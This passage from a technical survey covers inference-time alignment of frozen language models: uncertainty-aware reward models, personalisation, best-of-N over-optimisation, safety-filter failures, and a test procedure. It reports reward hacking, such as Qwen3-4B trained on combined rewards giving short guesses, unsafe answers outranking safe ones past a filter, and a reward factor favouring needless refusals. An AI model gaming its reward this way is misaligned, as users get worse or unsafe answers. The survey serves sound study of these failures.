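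They then subtract either k·s or k·s² from the mean reward, where k sets the strength of the penalty. With k = 1, the variance penalty (k·s²) reduces A's reward to −0.25 and B's to 1.46. This penalty is larger than the standard-deviation penalty (k·s) when s is above 1 and smaller when s is below 1.

The test used best-of-N with a frozen model of 1.4 billion parameters, which generated 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts. A reward model with 7 billion parameters, trained on human choices, stood in for the true preferences. This large model labelled the training data for a reward model with 70 million parameters, which selected the answers, and the large model then scored the selected answers. Without a penalty, the small model's scores kept rising with N, but the large model's scores eventually fell. Both penalties reduced this over-optimisation, the variance penalty perhaps slightly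 more. Averaging several separately trained reward models also clearly beat using one, and adding the Laplace penalty to the average helped further.

Doubling every standard deviation and halving k would leave the ranking unchanged under the standard-deviation penalty. The experiment therefore suggests that the method correctly identifies which answers to penalise, but it cannot show that the standard deviations are the right size.

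### Rewards made of sparse factors

The Bayesian non-negative reward model, which Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, propose, builds uncertainty into the training. An answer's reward is

r(x, y) = θ₁Φ₁ + … + θ_KΦ_K,

where θ_i measures how strongly factor i is present in the answer and Φ_i is a weight that all answers share. There are 1,024 factors, and no θ_i or Φ_i can be negative. For example, if an answer has θ = (2, 0, 1) and the shared weights are (0.5, 0.3, 0), its reward is 1. The third factor, which might track length, has no effect because its shared weight is zero.

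Both sets of variables have a Gamma(1, 1) prior, whose density e^(−θ) favours small values. The uncertainty in θ is meant to cover ambiguity in people's judgements, and the uncertainty in Φ covers what the model has not learned about the factors. The exact posterior is intractable, so Duan and colleagues use variational inference. A language model reads the answer and outputs the shape and scale of a Weibull distribution for each θ_i. This distribution covers only positive values and is easy to sample from. Training maximises

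expected log-likelihood of the choices − η · [KL(q(θ) ‖ prior) + KL(q(Φ) ‖ prior)],

where q is the approximate posterior and the choices follow the Bradley-Terry model.

The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of reward models built on Gemma 2B after training on 40,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback. The other three columns show accuracy on datasets the models did not train on. InfoRM is an earlier method that limits how much information about the text can reach the score.

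| Reward model | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 | 64.5 |
| Average of three | 69.9 | 72.2 | 71.1 | 65.2 |
| InfoRM | 71.6 | 83.9 | 71.4 | 71.2 |
| Bayesian non-negative | 74.2 | 83.6 | 75.2 | 72.5 |

The Bayesian model's advantage over InfoRM is much smaller than its advantage over the ordinary model, and it does not always hold. With the newer Gemma 2 and 400,000 training pairs, InfoRM scored 80.7% on RewardBench, against 79.5% for the Bayesian model. The Bayesian model also seems to tolerate bad labels. When the researchers reversed a quarter of the 40,000 labels, it scored 67.6% on RewardBench with Gemma 2B, against 61.1% for the ordinary model.

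In a best-of-N test, frozen Gemma models wrote up to 405 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and a separate 7-billion-parameter reward model judged the selected answers. With Gemma 2, the ordinary reward model gave its own selections the highest scores, but the judge rated them lowest. The judge's scores for the Bayesian model's selections did not decline as N grew.

It is less clear that the Bayesian treatment caused these gains. Duan and colleagues weighted the term for each answer's θ by η = 10⁻⁵, whereas ordinary variational inference would give it full weight. Cutting η by a further factor of ten left RewardBench accuracy at 72.7%, so the prior seems to matter little for that result. They also used a learning rate five times as high as for the baselines. The best-of-N test did not subtract a penalty for uncertainty, so any protection came from better scores.

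The improvement probably comes partly from a weaker preference for long answers. On a set of pairs where the worse answer is longer and better formatted, the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.49 to 0.12. Accuracy on these pairs rose only from 33.6% to 36.3%, so the model still got most of them wrong.

The factors are also easier to inspect than an ordinary reward, and inspecting them can reveal problems. One of the 20 factors with the largest shared weights responds strongly to needless refusals, such as declining to explain how to blow up a balloon. Since no weight can be negative, this factor raises the reward for these refusals.

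### Inferring a user's preferences from past choices

Even when the average reward is known exactly, a particular user's preferences remain uncertain. In *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, Hong, Tang and Wang (2026) train a reward model whose prompt includes examples of a user's choices. For a new pair of answers, the model outputs a distribution over z, the probability that this user would choose the first one.

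The prior on z is Beta(1, 1), under which all values from 0 to 1 are equally likely. If we could ask about the same pair repeatedly, each choice of the first answer would add 1 to the first number and each choice of the second would add 1 to the second. After six choices of the first answer and two of the second, the posterior would be Beta(7, 3), with a mean of 0.7. But the examples in the prompt are about other questions, so there is nothing to count. The network instead estimates the mean μ and the concentration τ, which is the sum of the two numbers. The loss for a training pair with N examples is

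−E[log z] + (λ/N) · KL(Beta(μτ, (1 − μ)τ) ‖ Beta(1, 1)),

where z now refers to the answer that the person preferred. Hong and colleagues prove that this loss is lowest at τ = 2 + N/λ and μ = (1 + N/λ)/(2 + N/λ). With one example and λ = 0.1, the value they chose, this is Beta(11, 1), with a mean of 0.92. Bayes' rule would require ten unanimous choices to reach that distribution, and the training pair supplies only one. If similar pairs carry conflicting labels, the best μ moves towards their average, but the best τ stays the same. In theory, then, the model's confidence depends on the number of examples and on λ, and not on how consistent the choices are.

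The model's accuracy on RM-Bench, a test set for reward models, rose from 60.5% with one example to 70.8% with 64. However, an ordinary reward model trained on the same preference data scored 70.2% with no examples. The main benefit is that examples can steer the model. When they favoured harmful or dishonest answers, the model followed the reversed preference up to 89% of the time, which a fixed reward model cannot do. Varying the mix of examples of helpful responses and justified refusals also moved the model gradually between the two objectives. With 32 examples, the prior term raised the hypervolume of this trade-off from 0.91 to 0.99.

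A different approach is to infer the preference vector itself. In Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, the reward for a user is w₁φ₁ + … + w_Kφ_K. All users share the reward functions φ_k, which the method learns from data, and the weights w_k differ between users. An encoder turns each of the user's past comparisons into a Gaussian with mean m_i and variance s_i² in a space of possible preferences. Multiplying these Gaussians gives the user's own distribution:

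1/s_u² = Σ_i 1/s_i², m_u = s_u² · Σ_i m_i/s_i².

In one dimension, if one comparison gives a Gaussian with mean 1 and variance 1 and another gives a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 0.25, they combine into a Gaussian with mean 0.2 and variance 0.2. Each reward function also has a Gaussian in the same space, and the functions whose Gaussians lie closest to the user's get the most weight. The prior is an equal mixture of the reward functions' Gaussians, which keeps new users near preferences that other people have shown. The prior is used only in the training loss, so the update multiplies together only the Gaussians from the comparisons.

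This update shrinks the variance with every comparison, even when the comparisons conflict. Two comparisons with means of −1 and 1 and variances of 1 give a combined variance of 0.5, just as they would if their means were equal. Lee and colleagues want the variance to reflect varied tastes as well as scarce data, but under this formula it reflects conflict only if the encoder gives each conflicting comparison a large variance.

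The method also makes predictions less confident when the reward functions disagree. If two functions with equal weight put an answer 3 points ahead and 1 point behind, its average lead is 1 and the variance of the lead is 4. The predicted chance that the user prefers it is

σ(1/√(1 + π · 4/8)) = 65%,

where π is the number 3.14, compared with 73% for a certain lead of 1 point. This treats a user who definitely wants an even mix the same as one whose tastes are unknown.

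With simulated users who had very different tastes, the method's accuracy for new users was 95.1%, compared with 90.5% for a single reward model for everyone. On two datasets of human choices, its accuracy was about 62% to 63%, compared with 60% to 61%. On PRISM, one of these datasets, the researchers varied the number of comparisons per new user from one to nine. The method's lead over the best competing method was largest with one comparison, at 1.9 points. The method also had the highest win rates in a best-of-N test.

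### Asking the user

New users have no past choices to learn from, so a system may have to ask for some. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *T-POP*, do this while steering a frozen model. In each round, the system writes two answers, the user picks one, and a small network that estimates the user's reward trains again on all the choices so far. For the first answer, the program takes the token v with the highest value of

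π_base(v | s) + ω · r(s, v),

where s is the text so far and ω sets the strength of the steering. Adding a reward to a probability is not the rule for the target distribution, and the program takes the top token without sampling.

The second answer gets a bonus for uncertainty, ν · √(dᵀV⁻¹d), where ν sets the size of the bonus and d is the difference between the gradients of the two answers' rewards. The matrix V starts at λI and grows by ddᵀ with each pair of answers. In one dimension, with λ = 1 and d = 2, the square root is 2 before any comparison and 2/√5 = 0.89 after one. It is close to the standard deviation from the Laplace approximation, but is added here instead of subtracted. In the example with A and B, adding one standard deviation gives 3.5 and 1.7, so this rule would show A to the user. That makes sense for learning, because the user's reaction to A is more informative.

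Training keeps the single best setting of the reward network's parameters θ, not a full posterior over them. The loss includes a penalty λ‖θ‖², which is equivalent to a Gaussian prior on θ centred on zero.

Qu and colleagues tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, with GPT-4o acting as a user who wanted creative, verbose, concise or uplifting text. Scores rose sharply over the first 20 comparisons and peaked after 40 to 60. GPT-4o chose the personalised answers over the base model's 94% of the time on average, compared with 89% when the researchers wrote the preference into the prompt.

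Much of the system's improvement seems to come from something other than the user's feedback. The system scored 0.656 with correct choices, 0.649 with 30% of them reversed and 0.610 with 50% reversed, compared with 0.451 for an untrained reward network. Choices that are wrong half the time carry no information about the user, yet more than three quarters of the gain over the untrained network remained.

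UserAlign, the method in *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2025), needs fewer comparisons because it only has to choose from a fixed pool of 20 texts or 40 images. It represents each response as a list of features and assumes that the user's reward is a weighted sum of them. It starts with all weight vectors up to a certain length, with no prior distribution over them, and discards those that contradict the user's choices. For example, if someone prefers a spicy dish to an otherwise identical mild one, UserAlign discards every vector with a negative weight on spice.

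The program finds the best response under its current estimate of the weights. It compares this with the response that could beat it by the most under any remaining weight vector, and stops when no response could beat it by more than a set margin. Discarding vectors this way is equivalent to applying Bayes' rule with a uniform prior and assuming the user never makes mistakes. The method works quickly, but one careless answer can permanently eliminate the user's true preferences.

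In a study, 960 people compared the selected response with the generator's default response. The table shows how often, in percent, they preferred the selected response when choosing food suggestions by their own tastes.

| Method | After 5 comparisons | After 10 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| UserAlign | 79.2 | 85.8 |
| Random comparisons, then best estimate | 73.3 | 76.7 |
| Random response, no comparisons | 43.8 | 43.8 |

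When participants played an assigned character instead, UserAlign reached 82.5% and 89.2%. When they chose images by their own tastes, its lead over random comparisons after 20 questions was 3 points, within the margin of error. Pădurean and colleagues treat each question separately, so the user has to start again with the next one. T-POP takes more comparisons but keeps what it has learned.

If a user has written enough before, the system may not need to ask anything. In *Rethinking Personalized Generation*, Ma, Zhang and Zhao (2026) train a small ranking network on a frozen model's internal representations of the question, the user's history and each candidate answer. The network is not Bayesian, but on all nine datasets it selected answers closer to the user's own writing than those selected by four general reward models with about 8 billion parameters. One of those reward models predicts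 a normal distribution for each score, but the uncertainty in a general score does not show what a particular user prefers.

### Are the uncertainties calibrated?

A model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match how often the outcomes occur, so answers given an 80% chance of being preferred win about 80% of the time. The table shows who checked calibration and which methods researchers tested with a frozen generator.

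| Method | Test with a frozen generator | Calibration check |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace approximation (Yang and colleagues) | Best-of-N | None |
| Sparse factors (Duan and colleagues) | Best-of-N | None |
| Examples in the prompt (Hong and colleagues) | None, only as a reward model and for training | Whether choices follow the mix of examples |
| Inferred weights (Lee and colleagues) | One best-of-N test, otherwise as a reward model | Predicted against actual choices |
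| T-POP (Qu and colleagues) | Token-by-token steering | None |
| UserAlign (Pădurean and colleagues) | Selection from a fixed pool | Guarantee for a slower version only |

Lee and colleagues provide the most direct evidence. On PRISM, the average gap between predicted and actual frequencies was 8.4 percentage points for an ordinary reward model and 2.7 for theirs. On a dataset of summaries, their model reduced the gap from 13.5 to 7.6 points with 100 training comparisons per user, but increased it slightly, from 11.6 to 12.2, with 150. Some of the users were new, but the texts were the same kind as in training.

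Hong and colleagues use "calibrated" in a different sense, to mean that the share of the model's choices that are reversed closely matches the share of examples reversed in the prompt. They measured this on moral dilemmas from a dataset that the model had not trained on, and the average gap was 7.6 points with 64 examples. This tests μ, the predicted preference, but not whether τ gives the right level of confidence.

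None of the studies compared predicted probabilities with actual choices on text unlike the training data, where detecting unreliable scores matters most for a guided system. The sparse-factor model's accuracy on new datasets is encouraging, but a model that is right 75% of the time is overconfident if it predicts 95%. With the Laplace approximation, strange text gets a high variance only if its reward depends on weights that the training data did not determine precisely. Repetitive nonsense that affects the network in much the same way as familiar text would get a low variance and a small penalty. Yang and colleagues could have tested this in their own setup by checking how often the large reward model agreed with the predicted preferences among the answers selected at large N.

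## Testing whether the guided model holds up

Since nobody has checked the uncertainty estimates on unusual text, a guided system needs direct tests.

A program that picks the answers with the highest scores tends to pick answers that were scored too high. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value. Freezing the base model does not help, because the search for high scores takes place outside it.

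### How a frozen model over-optimises

Suppose 0.5% of the base model's answers are confident nonsense that the reward model scores above every good answer. Best-of-16 returns nonsense 8% of the time, best-of-256 72% and best-of-1,024 99%, even though the KL divergence from the base model is at most 5.9. Lowering β also makes the nonsense more common. If its reward is 3 points above that of every other answer, the target distribution gives it 9% of the probability at β = 1, 67% at β = 0.5 and 99.9% at β = 0.25. Freezing the base model guarantees only that it could have written each answer, and a strong guide can still make rare answers common.

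Ordinary random errors are less harmful. If an answer's quality and the error in its score are independent and normally distributed with equal spread, half of any increase in the score is real, however large N is, so more search still helps. Quality falls only if the errors get worse among the highest-scoring answers.

### One turning point, or several

Khalaf and colleagues define reward hacking at generation by a threshold beyond which stronger selection still raises the reward model's score and the KL divergence but lowers the true reward. Their main theorem is that, as selection gets stronger, the average true reward either moves in one direction throughout or reverses direction exactly once.

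The theorem has three conditions. As selection gets stronger, the higher of any two scores must become more probable relative to the lower. The rate at which an answer's log-probability changes with the strength of selection must increase with its score. The true reward must be bounded and non-negative. Best-of-N meets the first two conditions. The paper calls the theorem the "inevitability of reward hacking", but under the theorem the true reward can also rise throughout, fall throughout, or fall and then rise.

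The theorem as stated is also too general. Suppose answers are worthless (quality 0) in the lower half of the scores, good (quality 1) from the median to the 99th percentile, worthless again from the 99th to the 99.99th, and good in the top 0.01%. This example meets all three conditions, but its average quality under best-of-N is 0.49 at N = 1, 0.90 at N = 10, 0.10 at N = 1,000 and almost 1 at N = 100,000, so it has two turning points. The conclusion does hold for best-of-N if quality rises and then falls as the score increases, which is the usual picture of over-optimisation.

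HedgeTune, their remedy, looks for the turning point. It converts each score to a percentile u among the base model's answers and uses a sample of answers with known true rewards to estimate the quality q(u) at each percentile. For best-of-N, the average quality is the integral of q(u) · N · u^(N−1), so its slope with respect to N is zero when

∫ q(u) (1 + N log u) u^(N−1) du = 0.

For example, let q(u) = u − u²⁵, which rises with the score for most answers but drops to zero at the top. The average quality is then N/(N + 1) − N/(N + 25). It is 0.46 for N = 1, peaks at 0.67 for N = 5 and falls to 0.27 for N = 64, while the average percentile of the chosen answer rises from 0.50 to 0.98.

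HedgeTune can also keep N fixed and tune β in importance sampling. The best β is the one at which the covariance between score and quality among the selected answers falls to zero.

In a controlled test, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 answers to one prompt and made the reward model wrong only for the top few percent of scores. With errors in the top 5%, tuning β gave about 10% more true reward than best-of-N when there were about 50 or more candidates. In a more realistic test, small reward models chose among 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. These models had been trained on up to 80,000 comparisons labelled by a larger reward model. When over-optimisation occurred, a well-chosen setting reached the peak true reward. When the small model's scores conflicted with the larger model's throughout, the best setting left the base model unsteered.

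HedgeTune needs true rewards for a sample of answers. Khalaf and colleagues suggest using a language model as a judge, or a reward model that takes too much compute to run all the time. If the judge makes the same mistakes as the guide, the calibration will miss them. With a real reward model, the curve may have several turning points, so it is worth plotting the whole curve before trusting the solution.

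### Capping the reward for each token

Users have a good reason to steer strongly. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, give the example of a base model that answers a political question with a left-leaning answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. If the neutral answer's reward is one point higher, the target distribution at β = 1 gives that answer a probability of only 23%. Tripling the reward gap raises this to 69%, but it would also triple the effect of any error in the reward.

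One experiment tested how strongly the reward can be weighted in ARGS, the method that scores unfinished answers with an ordinary reward model. A frozen Qwen3-8B answered 1,000 prompts at reward strengths (1/β) of 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2, and GPT-4 compared 300 of the answers with the base model's own. At 0.5 there was no sign of over-optimisation. At higher strengths the average reward rose, but the guided answers won or tied fewer than 40% of the comparisons and lost more than 60%.

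The remedy was to cap the reward for each token at 2 or 5. This lowered the average reward but gave consistently better win-or-tie rates at the higher strengths. With the cap at 2, over-optimisation did not occur at any strength tested.

If rewards lie between 0 and B, the guide can change the odds between two tokens by a factor of at most exp(B/β). With B = 2 and 1/β = 2, that factor is 55, so a token that is 100 times less likely than another under the base model cannot become the more likely of the two. Without a cap, a reward gap of 10 points would change the odds by a factor of 485 million. However, this experiment capped rewards only from above, so a very negative reward could still make a good token extremely unlikely.

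A cap also removes the distinction between good and excellent answers. Wang, Lin and colleagues therefore propose a smooth step, B · σ(a(r − m)), where a sets the steepness and the threshold m depends on the prompt. On prompts from SHP, a dataset of Reddit questions, the average reward with ARGS was 3.26 without a cap, 3.29 with a simple cap and 3.40 with the smooth step. With a guide based on a value function, the averages were 3.10, 2.96 and 3.37. The base model alone scored 2.95. Their proof that a threshold is optimal assumes that the reward model's score measures what the user wants, so only the bound B protects against errors in that score.

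### Adapting to the spread of scores

A fixed limit is too strict for some prompts and too loose for others. In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) try to set the caution for each prompt by bounding the regret, the gap between the true reward of the best possible policy and the one obtained. If the selection rule gives each answer a weight w, the part of the bound that depends on the rule is

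2 exp(−N · E[w]/max w) + ε · √E[w²]/E[w] − gain.

The averages are over the base model's answers, ε is the reward model's root-mean-square error on them, and the gain is the increase in the average score. The first term covers the risk of drawing too few candidates, and the second covers errors that selection magnifies.

For example, a rule might choose at random among the top 1% of answers, giving them a weight of 1 and all others a weight of 0. The ratio in the second term is then 1/√0.01 = 10. A reward model with a typical error of 0.02 on ordinary answers could therefore be off by 0.2 on the selected ones.

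Hsu and colleagues compare two kinds of weights. Exponential weights, exp(r/λ), where λ plays the role of β, favour high scores strongly. Linear weights, 1 + r/λ, are much more cautious. At λ = 0.1, an answer with a reward of 1 gets 148 times the weight of one with 0.5 under the exponential rule, but only 1.8 times under the linear rule. Best-of-Tails moves between the two with

w = [1 + (α − 1)r/λ]^(1/(α−1)),

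where α here is a number between 1 (exponential) and 2 (linear), not the preference vector.

The choice of α depends on how many answers score close to the maximum. If the share within u of the maximum is u^(1/κ), then 32% of answers are within 0.1 of it at κ = 2, but only 0.01% at κ = 0.25. The analysis favours linear weights when κ is large, because high scores are common and selecting harder for them gains little. It favours exponential weights when κ is small, because finding a rare good answer takes strong selection. The program estimates κ from the highest-scoring candidates and sets α = 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀), where κ₀ is a typical value across prompts.

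The tests used mathematics and multiple-choice questions with known answers, three base models, four reward models and up to 1,024 candidates. As the number of candidates grew, the accuracy of best-of-N often peaked and then fell while its scores kept rising. Linear weights avoided this decline but stopped improving early. Best-of-Tails also avoided it and was more accurate than linear weights. The pattern was similar on AlpacaFarm, where a separate reward model judged the answers.

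However, the spread of scores does not show whether the scores are right. Two reward models could have identical score distributions even if only one is accurate for the highest-scoring answers, and Best-of-Tails would treat them the same way. The estimate of κ is also noisy with fewer than 50 candidates. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) also raises the concern that existing cautious rules reject unusual but good answers. Its own cautious method kept improving as N grew.

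### Calibrating an ensemble

Several models can check one another, provided that the system knows how much to trust each. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, combine them as

π(y|x) ∝ π_base(y|x)^a · exp(ω₁r₁(x, y) + … + ω_m r_m(x, y)).

SLOP stands for "sharpened logarithmic opinion pool". The formula differs from the usual target in the exponent a, which adjusts the base model's temperature. If two answers have base probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, a = 2 changes them to 0.69 and 0.31, and a = 0 makes them equal. Calibration finds a and the weights ω by gradient ascent on a few hundred questions with known answers. The weights can be negative, so the method can learn to favor answers that a misleading reward model scores low.

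The first test was on ScienceQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, some with images. The base model answered 63.4% correctly. The researchers paired it with an artificial reward model whose accuracy they could set, used 200 questions for calibration and tested on the other 4,041. Following the reward model alone gives the reward model's own accuracy, so a 30% accurate one would cut the system's accuracy by more than half. With calibrated, non-negative weights, accuracy fell back to the base model's level as the reward model got worse. When the reward model was less than 40% accurate, which is about chance, a negative weight let the system use the reward model's mistakes as evidence.

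On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the ensemble had four language models. One generated up to 200 candidate answers, and the others helped score them by the probability they assigned to each. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over different numbers of candidates.

| Model that writes the answers | One answer | Best-of-N | SLOP, sampled | SLOP, highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
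| Gemma-3-1B | 43.7 | 59.4 | 60.1 | 62.8 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 44.1 | 63.2 | 64.2 | 66.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.6 | 75.5 | 76.1 | 76.9 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5 | 84.5 | 83.9 | 84.3 |

The best-of-N column shows the strongest of five simple scoring rules, so it is a demanding baseline. SLOP beat it by one to three points when weaker models generated the answers, but did not beat it when Phi-3.5-mini, the strongest model, generated them. Much of the improvement seems to come from learning how much weight to give each model. When Gemma generated the answers, calibration gave Phi a weight of 33.9 and Gemma almost none.

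These tests had a single correct answer to calibrate against, which helpfulness and harmlessness lack. Fitting all the weights to one answer would override the user's preference vector. A sensible adaptation would calibrate an ensemble within each objective and let the user set the balance between objectives.

### When the prompts change

A calibrated guide may still fail on prompts unlike those used for calibration. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, trained small models with 0.5 billion parameters on comparisons about helpfulness, then had them label comparisons about harmlessness. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the labels from one small model won 61.4% of comparisons, against 67.0% with the correct labels. Averaging three small models gave 62.7%, and learning how much weight to give each gave 64.0%. The damage was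 sometimes worse in image classification, where, on 11 of 19 kinds of corrupted image, the large model ended up less accurate than the small model that supplied its labels.

This evidence is indirect because the small models supervised training and did not guide a frozen model. Wang, Lin and colleagues ran a more direct test, in which they trained a value function on the SHP questions and used it on HarmfulQA, a set of prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. Their method had the highest reward of those compared, but the same reward model supplied the training rewards and scored the answers, so the result does not show whether the answers were less harmful.

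The researchers also report a clear failure with Llama 3 8B as the base model. Value functions trained on 10 answers to each of 10,000 prompts brought almost no improvement. With one reward model, performance dropped even under weak steering. With another, the best gain was 0.06 points, and doubling the data did not help. ARGS, which needs no value function, raised the average reward from −0.24 to 1.87 on the same kind of prompts. The researchers suspect the cause is a mismatch between Llama's answers to the training prompts and its answers to the test prompts.

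In *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026) determine whether there is a limit to what a guide can learn from preference data even when the prompts do not change. They consider rewards that are either 1 (good) or 0 (bad). The training data consists of prompts with several answers from the base model, each labelled correctly as good or bad. The guide must then pick a good answer from a new set of candidates.

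Hanneke and colleagues prove that a finite amount of data is enough exactly when the "alignment dimension" of the set of rewards is finite. This dimension is the largest number d of answer pairs for which each of the 2^d possible patterns of winners fits some reward in the set. For example, suppose each reward approves either all answers up to some length or all answers above it. In a single pair, either answer can win, but with two pairs, no reward can favour the shorter answer in one and the longer in the other, so the dimension is 1. If rewards can label answers in any way, the dimension is infinite.

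The base model must also have at least a fixed probability γ of writing a good answer to every prompt. Drawing (1/γ) log(1/ε) candidates is then enough to include a good answer with probability 1 − ε. For γ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, that is about 46 candidates. The theorem assumes that new prompts come from the same distribution as the training prompts, so its guarantee does not apply if the domain changes. It also covers only one objective.

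### Failures that come from combining objectives

Using several rewards can help guard against reward hacking. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) recommends splitting a complex goal into explicit parts, because a single score cannot represent the goal faithfully. But combining the parts also creates new ways to fail.

Errors that the reward models share don't cancel when the rewards are combined. If every model gives long answers the same bonus, the combined reward includes the full bonus for any preference vector, because the weights sum to 1. Independent errors partly cancel. With two equally weighted rewards whose errors each have a standard deviation of 1, the error in the weighted sum has a standard deviation of 0.71 if the errors are independent and 1 if they are always equal.

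Adding reward models for the same objective helps less when their errors are correlated. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino derive the accuracy of m equally good models on a yes-or-no question as

Φ(√(m/(s²(1 + η(m − 1))))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, η is the correlation between the models, and s is the spread of a model's evidence relative to its average lead for the correct answer. With s = 2, one model is right 69% of the time. Four independent models reach 84%, but four with a correlation of 0.5 reach only 74%, and no number of such models can exceed 76%.

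A noisy reward for one objective also worsens results on the others. Suppose helpfulness and harmlessness are independent, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the system picks the best of 16 answers by their equally weighted sum. If both rewards are accurate, the chosen answer is on average 1.25 standard deviations more helpful than a typical answer. If the harmlessness reward contains random errors with a standard deviation of 3, this falls to 0.53, even though the helpfulness reward is still accurate, because the errors mostly determine the ranking.

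Using harmlessness as a filter is no safer if the filter makes mistakes. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) studies systems that sample N answers, discard those a safety model rejects, and return the remaining answer with the highest reward. If 1% of the base model's answers are unsafe, pass the filter and have a higher reward than every safe answer, the system returns an unsafe one 63% of the time at N = 100 and 99% at N = 500. In the paper's language-model experiments, failures increased with N because unsafe answers that passed the filter became more likely to outrank every safe candidate.

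Wachi and colleagues also prove a limit on the damage for rules that stay close to the filtered distribution. If a share κ of the answers that pass the filter is unsafe, the chance of returning one is at most

κ + √((C − 1)κ(1 − κ)),

where C measures how strongly the rule concentrates on particular answers and equals 1 if it picks among them at random. With κ = 1% and C = 2, the limit is 11%, however many candidates there are. The rule limits how far selection can amplify the filter's mistakes, but it cannot remove the unsafe answers that got through.

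Even accurate rewards can conflict badly during training. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, trained Qwen3-4B to give answers that are both correct and short. When the two rewards were added together, the model solved only 22% of problems in at least one of four attempts. Brevity was easier to achieve than correctness, so the model often gave a short guess. Rewarding brevity only when the answer was correct raised this figure to 58%, and responses were 44% shorter than after training for correctness alone.

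This failure may be milder when the base model is frozen. The proof covers repeated training steps without a KL penalty, where a small advantage accumulates. With a fixed β and equal weights, the probabilities of an answer that is only correct and one that is only short are multiplied by the same factor, so their ratio doesn't change.

The table shows which of these failures researchers have measured with a frozen base model.

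| Failure | Evidence with a frozen base |
|---|---|
| Over-optimising one reward | Measured by Khalaf and colleagues, Hsu and colleagues, and others |
| Amplified mistakes of a safety filter | Measured by Wachi and colleagues for best-of-N |
| A noisy reward | Measured with one objective, but not for its effect on others |
| Errors shared between objectives | Calculation only |
| An easy objective crowding out a hard one | Measured only in training |
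| Preference vectors unseen in training | No direct test |

The last gap affects guides that take the preference vector as an input. PARM draws its training vectors at random from the full range, so its test vectors are never far from ones it has trained on. Nobody has withheld part of the range from training, such as all harmlessness weights between 0.4 and 0.6, to test whether the guide works for the withheld weights.

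### What freezing does and does not secure

Because the language model is frozen, switching off the guide restores its original next-token distribution exactly. This makes it easy to withdraw a bad reward model or compare guided answers with unguided ones.

The base model's undesired behaviour is just as easy to restore. In Lin and Zhang's safety test, guidance cut the Llama model's rate of harmful answers by about half. If the guide crashes, or someone with the weights runs the model without it, the model loses that protection. A wrong guide can also be worse than none. In the ScienceQA test, following a poor reward model would be much less accurate than ignoring it. Any safety from the guide therefore depends on the guide always running and on its scores being right for the prompts in use.

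### A test procedure

The following tests cover these failures. They need one set of prompts for choosing the settings and another for the final results.

1. **Switch the guide off.** With the same random seed and software, the output should match the original model's exactly. If it does not, something besides the guide has changed, such as an adapter that is still active. These answers also serve as the baseline for the other tests.

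2. **Sweep the strength of the steering.** Increase N from 1 to 1,024 in powers of two, or halve β repeatedly, for several preference vectors. In over-optimisation, the guide's score keeps rising while the quality found by an independent judge peaks and then falls. If both fall and the text becomes repetitive or incoherent, the steering has pushed the base model too far from fluent text. If neither changes much, the guide is too weak or has little useful information.

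3. **Score each objective with an independent judge.** The judge should not share the guide's training data, and some human ratings should check it. Reward models can disagree widely. Wang, Lin and colleagues found that two of them disagreed on 40% of answer pairs and chose the same best answer out of ten only 20% of the time. A gain that appears under the guide's own reward model but vanishes under several others probably comes from its quirks. With 300 comparisons, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3 points, so smaller differences mean little.

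4. **Perturb one reward.** Add random noise to the harmlessness scores, or shuffle them among the candidates for each prompt, and leave the other rewards alone. Some loss of harmlessness is expected. If helpfulness also drops sharply, the faulty reward is contaminating the rest. When Wang, Lin and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 1 to their single reward, average rewards under the smooth step fell by 0.02 at most. Next, add a constant to one reward. Fixed weights should give the same answers as before, while RMOD may shift all its weight to another objective. Chen and colleagues' CAGE needs this test too, since its stability theorem covers only minute errors at the settings they used.

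5. **Change the prompt domain.** Take a guide trained on everyday questions and try it on medical questions, harmful requests or another language. If its own scores rise as usual but the judge sees no improvement over the base model, the guide has not transferred. A small labelled set of answer pairs from the new domain can confirm this, because the guide's accuracy on them will be close to 50%.

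6. **Withhold some preference vectors.** Train without part of the range, then test inside the gap. If the guide has learned the trade-off, the results should lie between those for the neighbouring vectors. A sudden jump, or answers that stay the same as the weights change, means that it has learned only the vectors it saw.

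## Comparing the result with retraining the base model

Retraining is the better choice if it would give better answers for less money, even when a guided system passes all of these tests. Training a separate model for every preference vector is the most expensive form of retraining, and several cheaper forms now exist.

### Averaging tuned copies

Rewarded Soups, the method of Rame and colleagues, uses the user's weights to average the parameters θ_i of copies tuned for separate objectives:

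θ(α) = α₁θ₁ + … + α_kθ_k.

The average of the best models is not generally the best model for the average reward. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Merge and Guide*, illustrate this with a "model" that has only two parameters, p and q, and two rewards:

r₁ = −(p − 1)² − (q − 1)², r₂ = −(p − 3)² − 4(q + 1)².

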